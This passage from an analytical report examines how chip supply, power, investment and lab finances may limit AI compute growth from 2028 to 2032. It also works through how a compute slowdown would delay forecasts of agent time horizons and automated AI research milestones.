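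The supply of data limits the size of training runs but not the number of chips, because labs that ran short of data could still use their chips for experiments and for serving users. *AI in 2030* reports that training datasets recently grew 2.7-fold a year and that high-quality human text is becoming scarce. It forecasts that images, video and synthetic data will fill the gap. Reasoning models ease the shortage because developers can use compute to generate practice material for them. The 2026 evidence on whether there will be enough data is thin. Anthropic's successful training runs of 10^26 FLOP were smaller than Grok 4's, so they don't show whether there is enough data for runs a thousand times larger.

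### Plausible growth rates for 2028 to 2032

These constraints suggest four growth rates for the total compute of a leading lab.

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | About 1,000-fold | World chip output speeds up until it also grows about fourfold a year |
| 2.5-fold | About 100-fold | Chip sales keep growing at their current rate, and the lab's share of world compute stays the same |
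| 2-fold | 32-fold | Power supply for AI grows about as fast as JLL's forecast allows |
| 1.5-fold | About 8-fold | Spending on chips levels off after 2027, or power grows no faster than the IEA projects |

Rates between twofold and 2.5-fold a year seem most likely. A lab that still has a small share of the world's compute in 2028 could grow faster for a year or two, but for fourfold growth to last through 2032, chip sales and power would have to depart from every trend since 2024. The stock of chips would still grow about 1.5-fold a year if companies stopped raising their budgets, so the lowest rate doesn't require a crash. Research compute could grow more slowly than any of these rates if labs continue to devote an increasing share of their chips to serving customers, as OpenAI did in 2025.

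## Whether investment can keep pace

Even if factories and power plants can supply more compute, someone has to pay for it. How much they have to pay depends on how fast chips improve, because a better chip performs more computation for the same price:

growth of compute purchases = growth of spending × improvement in compute per dollar

According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, has grown about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends let the companies buy about 2.2 times as much compute each year (1.7 × 1.3). Chip sales have grown faster, at 2.5-fold a year, perhaps because chips took a rising share of budgets. On a log scale, larger budgets account for two-thirds of the 2.2-fold growth and better chips for the other third.

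### If spending stopped growing

The previous section's estimate of how compute would grow under flat spending assumed that no one retires old chips. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, includes an equation that allows for retirements:

yearly change in stock = purchases − 0.3 × stock

The 30% loss covers both chips that fail and chips that newer ones make obsolete. The next table applies the equation to the same case, in which chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and spending then stays flat.

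| Year | Growth of stock, chips improve 30% a year, none retired | Chips improve 30% a year, 30% retired | Chips don't improve, 30% retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2029 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 2030 | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 2031 | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 2032 | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.05-fold |

If chips stop improving, the stock levels off when retirements equal purchases. At that point it is 3.3 times yearly purchases, or about 2.4 times the stock at the end of 2027. If chips keep improving by 30% a year, the stock keeps growing, eventually also by 30% a year.

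Actual retirements are probably well below 30%, since obsolete chips still work. In a sponsored article in The Information, Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave says that Nvidia's old V100 and A100 chips still earn good returns. The same article gives six years as the usual estimate of a chip's life. On that estimate, chips bought in 2027 would run until 2033, so the column without retirements is the better guide for the next few years.

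Flat spending might also buy more compute than these figures suggest. In GATE, the cost of adding compute rises faster than the amount added, because suppliers hit bottlenecks when everyone expands at once. If spending leveled off, some of that extra cost would disappear.

Financial analysts expect something close to this case. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. But analysts have been too cautious before. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters data reported by The Next Web (2026).

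### What the cloud companies have promised

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are set to spend about $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). At the end of October, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

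This total is a poor guide to spending in any one year. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion includes orders for hardware and energy, but also some content deals at Alphabet and Amazon unrelated to data centers.

The companies used to pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generated, but that cash is no longer enough. Epoch AI found in June that their operating cash flow was growing only 23% a year, against 70% for capex, and that capex would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. On those trends, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) would have turned negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Stanciuc reports that it was already negative at both by October 2026.

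All five companies were still profitable in June. Capex reduces cash at once but counts against profit only gradually, as the equipment ages. The companies can therefore borrow or sell shares, and have started to do so on a large scale. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon has sold bonds.

### What the labs are spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they depend on other companies' capital spending and pay for the compute over time. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

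Anthropic can afford this growth only because its revenue has grown just as quickly. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year, enough to keep up with fourfold growth in compute spending.

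The company nevertheless went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought on short contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

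Long contracts are cheaper but harder to get out of. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion, roughly the company's current annual revenue, falls due within 12 months, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Agreements that Anthropic can end, or that depend on conditions not yet met, account for only $214 billion of the total. Some of the others require payment even if the company doesn't use the capacity.

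These commitments would not keep compute spending growing fourfold a year. The $447.5 billion averages about $105 billion a year through 2030, only 2.6 times what Anthropic spends now. Fourfold growth would pass that level in less than nine months. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts, but this would make little difference. To keep its spending growing at the present rate beyond 2027, Anthropic would have to sign many more contracts, and its suppliers would have to believe it could pay.

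### How horizons pay for compute

Investment depends partly on the growth in time horizons that it supports. Agents that can do longer tasks are worth more to customers, so revenue rises. Higher revenue lets a lab sign larger contracts for compute, suppliers borrow against those contracts to buy chips, and the chips help produce agents with longer horizons.

Recent revenue growth fits this account. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) report that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. They suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of about five hours. But they warn that the effect of such a threshold can fade. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and then its growth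 slowed to threefold.

The same loop can make a slowdown worse. Let *e* be the elasticity of horizons to compute, and *s* the percentage by which spending rises when horizons rise by 1%. Suppose investors become nervous and cut the log growth rate of spending by x. Horizons then grow more slowly by e·x, which reduces revenue and cuts spending growth by a further s·e·x, and so on. If e·s is less than 1, the whole reduction in spending growth is:

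x / (1 − e·s)

In 2025, the two labs' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold and horizons grew about tenfold, so *s* is roughly 0.67 if spending follows revenue. The next table uses three values of *e* from earlier in the report. In each case, the investors' initial cut alone would reduce spending growth from fourfold to twofold a year.

| Basis for e | e | e·s | Spending growth after the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
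| Llama and Qwen models, methods held fixed | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5-fold a year |
| Original pace of horizon growth | 0.86 | 0.58 | Falls 22% a year |
| Latest pace of horizon growth | 1.67 | 1.12 | No stable rate |

When e·s is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last, and growth either accelerates or collapses. Compute has grown fairly steadily for years, which suggests that e·s is below 1. It could still be large enough for a loss of confidence to make budgets fall.

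The estimate of *s* is probably too high because it is based on the assumption that all revenue growth came from longer horizons. Some of that growth came from diffusion, as more people started using abilities that models already had. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving. Long contracts would also slow the reversal.

On the other hand, those contracts put a lab at serious financial risk if its revenue falls. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they can leave much faster than Anthropic can end a data center lease. Better models also don't always bring in more money. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

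Some suppliers also invest in their customers. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's compute over ten years, while Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to add $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could lose both a large customer and money on its investment.

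### What GATE implies about investment

In GATE, investment depends on the value AI is expected to create. A single imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize the value of consumption over time. Once effective compute passes a threshold, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Automation raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the gain in AI.

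This planner looks ahead, so it invests before the revenue arrives. With the default settings, it immediately puts about a fifth of world output into AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that.

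Under an optional setting, investors give even odds that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and they revise their beliefs as results come in. With this setting and another in which developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why actual investment is still much lower. They took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside AI's possible harms.

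A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that GATE doesn't include lenders. Its planner can use any of the world's resources, while Anthropic has to convince lenders to fund its spending. GATE is useful for showing that very high spending could be rational if full automation is near, but it can't show whether actual investors would keep funding AI through several years of disappointing revenue.

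### Whether financing is already a limit

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI argues that financing is not a bottleneck. He studies Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue at the time. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

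The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. If selling the chips doesn't cover the debt, Broadcom, which supplies them, makes up most of the shortfall on $30 billion of the loans.

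Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. The difference of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported lenders also get their money back first. On $30 billion, that difference would add about $825 million a year in interest, which Anthropic could now easily afford.

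Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings for Anthropic, stops paying.

These deals are good evidence that lenders will finance future growth. If Anthropic's payments repay the whole $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest, it will pay roughly $8 billion a year, nearly all its revenue when it announced the plan. But lenders accepted the risk of Anthropic defaulting without Broadcom's backing on only 13% of the chip debt, and nobody knows how much more they would have lent on those terms.

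Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion, 20 times as much as in that deal. Google's support may also become less valuable, because its parent company, Alphabet, now spends more cash than its business generates.

The case that capital is already scarce rests mainly on the cloud companies' cash flow. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated early in 2026 that capex would use about 92% of that cash flow this year, a higher share than during the dot-com boom, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. If capex and cash flow are equal in 2026 and keep growing at 70% and 23% a year, the companies would have to raise about $1.1 trillion in 2028. Morgan Stanley projects total AI-related bond sales of $570 billion in 2026, about half that amount, according to scenarica's *The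 Crossover*.

The sponsored article in The Information states the claim most directly in its title, *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*. It reports on a panel of executives from three AI cloud companies, which need to raise capital themselves. The executives' remarks hardly support the title. Robbins said capital markets would always have money for projects with creditworthy customers, and Charles Fisher of Lambda said the difficulty was partly timing, since data centers take years to build and demand arrives sooner.

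Hutcheson has the better evidence for 2026 and 2027. Spending rose about as fast as ever in the year that cash flow ran out, so a shortage of cash has evidently not held back spending yet. But he limits his conclusion to the near term, and the cash-flow figures matter more for later years, when borrowing would have to be much larger.

### Spending and revenue around 2030

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The next table shows how much the world would have to spend in 2030 for its stock of compute to grow at four rates from 2028 on. It assumes $1 trillion of spending in 2027, a 30% yearly improvement in chips, no retired chips, and world output of $130 trillion in 2030.

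The last column gives the yearly revenue needed to justify everything spent from 2025 to 2030. If data centers last six years and investors want a 10% return, each dollar of capex has to bring in about 23 cents a year. Operating costs add another 2 cents, based on Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site, which costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

| Yearly growth of world compute | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output | Revenue needed in 2031 |
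|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | $36 trillion | 28% | $13 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | $7 trillion | 5% | $3.7 trillion |
| 2-fold | $3 trillion | 2% | $2.1 trillion |
| 1.5-fold | $0.8 trillion | 0.6% | $1.1 trillion |

Fourfold growth would take an even larger share of world output than GATE's planner chooses, so it is not feasible unless AI has already transformed the economy. The other rows are less extreme. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The market would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year for five years to reach $3.7 trillion by 2031, which is much slower than the leading labs are growing now. Reaching $2.1 trillion would require 1.6-fold growth a year.

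These revenue figures leave out salaries and other costs, so the labs would need to earn more. But companies use some AI chips to choose advertisements and social media posts, and the money this brings in doesn't count as generative AI revenue. Data center buildings also last longer than six years, which somewhat lowers the revenue needed.

The economists Jessica and Jonathan Wachter asked what companies must expect if their investment plans are rational. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes their finding that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by 170% and that, in a moderate scenario, the sector would grow from 3% of GDP to 8% by 2030. At the current size of the US economy, 8% is about $2.6 trillion a year, which is between the revenue needed for twofold growth and for 2.5-fold growth. The companies may be wrong, or they may be overbuilding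 to keep ahead of their rivals.

Revenue may eventually justify the investment but arrive too late to pay for it. With 2.5-fold growth, the world would spend $7 trillion in 2030, nearly twice the revenue needed a year later. Even if AI companies put all of that revenue into data centers, they would need more than $3 trillion in outside financing, almost six times the AI bond sales projected for 2026. With twofold growth, they would need about $0.9 trillion. Financing therefore looks manageable for twofold growth through 2030, but 2.5-fold growth would probably require revenue to keep growing much faster than 1.8-fold a year.

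## How forecast dates move if compute growth slows

If a leading lab's compute grows 2- to 2.5-fold a year around 2030 instead of fourfold, the slowdown will delay only the milestones that agents have not reached by then. The length of the delay depends on how far agents still have to go and how closely time horizons follow compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* calculated such delays in November 2025, assuming that horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth. Horizons have since grown so fast that agents may reach some of its milestones before any slowdown starts.

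### The forecast based on OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker started from OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the computation a dollar buys would keep rising as fast as it had from 2018 to 2025. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that.

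In the slowdown scenario, agents reach one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend line. The delay is two years for one-week tasks at 50% and seven years for one-month tasks at 80%. Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario primarily illustrative and released a web app that converts any other compute path into a time horizon forecast.

### A rule for the delay

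A short formula reproduces this pattern. Let d be the horizon's doubling time before the slowdown, and N the number of doublings an agent still needs when the slowdown begins. On the old trend, those doublings take N·d. If the log growth rate of compute falls to a fraction r of its old value and horizon growth falls with it, each doubling takes d/r instead. The delay is the difference:

delay = N·d × (1/r − 1)

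N·d is the time left on the old trend, so each remaining year adds 1/r − 1 years of delay. The table applies this formula to compute that had been growing fourfold a year.

| Compute growth after the slowdown | r | Delay per year left on the old trend | Delay per doubling, if d is 3.6 months | Delay per doubling, if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.66 | 6 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
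| 2-fold a year | 0.50 | 12 months | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 1.4-fold a year | 0.24 | 37 months | 11 months | 22 months |

If five doublings remain and each would have taken seven months at the old pace, the three slowdowns delay the forecast date by a year and a half, three years and nine years. The last increase is so large because r is in the denominator, so each further cut in compute growth adds more delay as growth approaches zero.

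Later milestones and those that require higher reliability are delayed more because more of their doublings fall after the slowdown. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it must double 2.3 more times to reach the same task length, and those extra doublings come at the end, when growth is slow. At seven months per doubling, halving compute growth delays an 80% milestone by 16 months more than the 50% milestone for the same task, provided that agents reach both after the slowdown begins.

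The formula also gives a rough idea of how severe OpenAI's projected slowdown was. Going from one-week to one-month tasks takes two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend, and added two years to the delay. Going from 50% to 80% takes about 16 months on the old trend and added three years. These figures imply an r between 0.3 and 0.4, which corresponds to compute growth of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than the rates that now look most likely for a leading lab. The four-year delay for one-month tasks would have been about two years with twofold annual growth, and about one year with 2.5-fold growth.

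All of these delays assume that methods improve more slowly when compute does. If methods kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only 13% to 28%, given the earlier range of estimates for algorithmic progress. A milestone would then be delayed by two to five months, instead of twelve, for each year it was away on the old trend. The formula also applies the whole slowdown at once, although the slowdown would take a year or more to fully affect methods, so it overstates the delay for milestones that were due soon after the slowdown.

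### Diminishing returns to compute

The delays are longer if compute becomes less effective as it grows. The Llama and Qwen models gave weak evidence that the elasticity of horizon to compute falls as compute rises, so Whitfill and colleagues ran a second version of their forecast with a falling elasticity. In that version, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% was seven years instead of two.

With diminishing returns, each doubling of the horizon requires a larger increase in compute than the last. If the next doubling takes seven months at the old rate of compute growth and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, five doublings take 52 months instead of 35. Halving compute growth from the start would double the time each of these takes, so the delay would also be 52 months instead of 35. Whitfill and colleagues concluded that the delay in their main forecast is a minimum if returns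 diminish and a maximum if they increase.

Later measurements don't support the seven-year figure. Since 2024, horizons have grown about twice as fast relative to training compute as they did before. Returns to compute may still have been falling while better methods more than made up for it, but a forecaster who relied on that decline would have been much too pessimistic. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra reached the one-week milestone before the slowdown that was expected to delay it.

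### Starting from the horizons of November 2026

The dates below illustrate how a later starting point changes the arithmetic. They start on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest estimates, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR has not given a matching 80% figure, so the table assumes 8 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

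| Milestone | Doublings needed | Date with 3.6-month doublings | Date with 7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One-month tasks at 80% | 4.4 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| One-year tasks at 50% | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| One-year tasks at 80% | 8.0 | April 2029 | July 2031 |

At the recent pace, agents would reach all four milestones before 2030, so a slowdown starting in 2030 would delay none of them. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, agents would still reach both one-month milestones before 2030.

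However, the slowdown could start sooner, because the two leading labs may have to stop quadrupling their compute around the end of 2027. The next table shows the delay in months if compute growth halves at the start of 2028 or 2030.

| Milestone | 2028, 3.6-month doublings | 2028, 7-month doublings | 2030, 3.6-month doublings | 2030, 7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
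| One-month tasks at 80% | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year tasks at 50% | 7 | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| One-year tasks at 80% | 15 | 42 | 0 | 18 |

The delays are about half as long if compute growth falls only to 2.5-fold, and about three times as long if it falls to 1.4-fold. For one-year tasks at 80% success, with seven-month doublings and a slowdown in 2030, the date moves from July 2031 to April 2032 with 2.5-fold growth, January 2033 with the slowdown described above, and April 2036 with 1.4-fold growth.

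Forecast dates depend more on how fast horizons grow over the next three years than on the slowdown in compute growth. If horizons double every 7 months instead of every 3.6, the forecast date for one-year tasks at 80% success is 27 months later, while halving compute growth in 2030 delays it by at most 18 months. The two effects interact, because slower horizon growth leaves more doublings to complete after compute growth slows.

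The starting horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler tested a 2.3-fold error in either direction, which would move every date in the first table by four months at the fast pace or eight at the slow one. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47% and bring the dates forward by one to four months. If the 80% horizon is only 2.9 hours, as the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests, agents would reach one-year tasks at 80% success in September 2029 at the fast pace and in May 2032 at the slow one.

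Agents are still far enough from 99% reliability on long tasks that a slowdown in compute growth could change when they reach it. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend. If METR's success curve has the shape implied by an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly 12 minutes. At the fast pace, agents would complete one-month tasks with 99% reliability in October 2029. With seven-month doublings, they would do so in July 2032, or in early 2035 if compute growth halved in 2030.

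The dates also slip if the milestone refers to real work. For the same models, the 80% horizons Naam derived from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap adds about five doublings. An 80% horizon of one year would then arrive in October 2030 at the fast pace, after the slowdown had begun. At the slow pace, it would arrive in mid-2034 without a slowdown and in late 2038 if compute growth halved. This assumes that horizons on real work double as quickly as those on METR's tasks, which Naam disputes.

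### The AI Futures Model

Other forecasting models include a compute slowdown but allow AI to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

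METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, models compute growth as slowing after 2030. It approximates the slowdown with growth that falls steadily from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. On this path, compute would reach the level that 2.6-fold annual growth gives in 2035 about two and a half years later, and the level it gives in 2041 about eight years later.

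Research automation can make up for some of the slowdown. In the model, AI first takes over more and more of the coding and later develops better research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Labor and compute are slight complements, so a shortage of chips still limits what automated researchers achieve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and human staff to slow, and progress to slow with it if AI's help is not counted.

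The published forecasts have depended far more on whether the horizon trend is superexponential, with each doubling needing less effective compute than the one before. According to METR's note, changing the parameter for this assumption could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If doublings don't get easier, agents need much more effective compute to reach the milestone, and much of it has to accumulate during the years of slow growth. A forecaster who is unsure about this parameter therefore can't estimate with much confidence how far a compute slowdown would delay the milestone.

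In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 63 minutes in February 2026, it would reach one year in about September 2029, so the mid-2028 date requires progress to speed up.

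In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies) and revenue. Their reasons were that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. These anchors make the forecast less dependent on METR's trend, but the model still relies on effective compute, and therefore on how fast compute grows.

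In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is well before a slowdown in compute growth in 2030. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The main reason for the forecast was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI is now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

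The median date was February 2027 in a rerun of the model that kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. It moved later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The simpler extrapolations, several of which assume no further acceleration, mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027. The latest gave mid-2028, which is still more than a year before 2030.

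The November forecast is only as reliable as METR's estimate. If something other than AI caused much of the acceleration, the August forecast is a better guide. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A slowdown in 2030 wouldn't change that median, but it would shift much of the probability after it to later dates.

### Kwa's simpler model

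Kwa built his model in February 2026 because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and is hard to understand. His model has eight and doesn't use time horizons. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then slows as described above. He also assumes that human research staff doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year afterward. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032.

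Methods improve according to this equation:

growth of S ∝ (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

S is the efficiency of methods, L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1−f) times as much labor as it would if people worked on all of them. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labor and compute, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. As effective compute, C·S, grows, f rises along an S-curve.

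In METR's note, the forecast date depends mostly on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Changing labor's share relative to compute makes little difference, because labor and compute both grow quickly. But METR kept the compute path fixed in this test, so the result doesn't show how much a compute slowdown would move the date.

The equation itself gives an answer for the later stages. Near full automation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as (C·S)^−v, where v is the speed at which effective compute turns into automation. Putting this into the equation and solving for steady growth gives:

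growth of S = [(ζ + α·v) × growth of C + α × growth of L] / (β − α·v)

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, methods improve at 1.3 times the growth rate of compute plus 0.37 times the growth rate of human labor. With human staff growing only 10% a year, labor contributes very little, so halving compute growth would nearly halve long-run progress, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

The forecast date isn't very late, because much of the automation happens before the slowdown and compute still nearly doubles every year in the early 2030s. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the drop in annual growth from 2.6-fold to roughly twofold would account for only about nine months of the wait until 2032. The same model would give a much later date if spending on chips were flat.

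Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall. In his account, progress hits a wall only if growth in compute and labor slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and labs find nothing new to spend resources on. Companies have already scaled up pretraining, several kinds of reinforcement learning, and inference, and he argues that finding one or two more things to scale could keep progress going. The parameters in his own model are educated guesses, and he didn't test the model on earlier years because AI automated too little research before 2025 for a useful test.

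### Whether timelines are bimodal

Some people at AI labs have described their timelines as bimodal. On this view, companies may reach human-level AI soon, while compute is still growing quickly. If they don't, keeping up the pace after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so compute growth would slow and the remaining progress would take many years of smaller gains in chips and methods.

The delay formula supports a weaker version of this claim. Suppose, for illustration, that on the old compute trend a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035. Suppose also that compute growth slows at the start of 2030 and that growth in time horizons slows in proportion.

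| Compute growth from 2030 | Chance per year before 2030 | Chance per year after 2030 | Median date | Date by which the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (no slowdown) | 12.5% | 12.5% | Start of 2031 | Early 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 12.5% | 8% | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 |
| 2-fold | 12.5% | 6% | Start of 2032 | Mid-2038 |
| 1.4-fold | 12.5% | 3% | Early 2034 | Early 2047 |

The chance per year of reaching a milestone drops in 2030, and the distribution gets a long tail but no second peak. A milestone that was due in early 2030 still arrives in 2030 under all four growth rates, so agents can still reach a milestone soon after the slowdown starts. The slowdown mostly changes the late dates. Even with twofold growth, the median moves by only a year, while the 90% date moves by more than four years.

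Feedback between AI and the resources behind it could add a second peak to the distribution of forecast dates. If AI becomes able to automate research before compute growth slows, later milestones may follow quickly. If it falls just short, they could be delayed by years. This would make dates for superintelligence more bimodal than dates for time horizons. Davidson considers the automation of research separately from the progress that follows. METR's report on Anthropic moved him strongly toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterward.

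The feedback between revenue and compute spending could also make both very early and very late dates more likely than the table suggests, because fast progress would tend to coincide with plentiful compute, and slow progress with scarce compute.

The claim also depends on compute growth falling sharply within a short period. Growth is more likely to decline in several steps, starting around 2028, which would spread the drop in probability over many years.

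The evidence since 2024 weakens the claim further, because time horizons began growing faster without faster growth in training compute. If companies can find new methods that have the same effect while their compute grows 2- or 2.5-fold a year, the chance of reaching a forecast milestone in a given year need not be much lower in the early 2030s than in the late 2020s.
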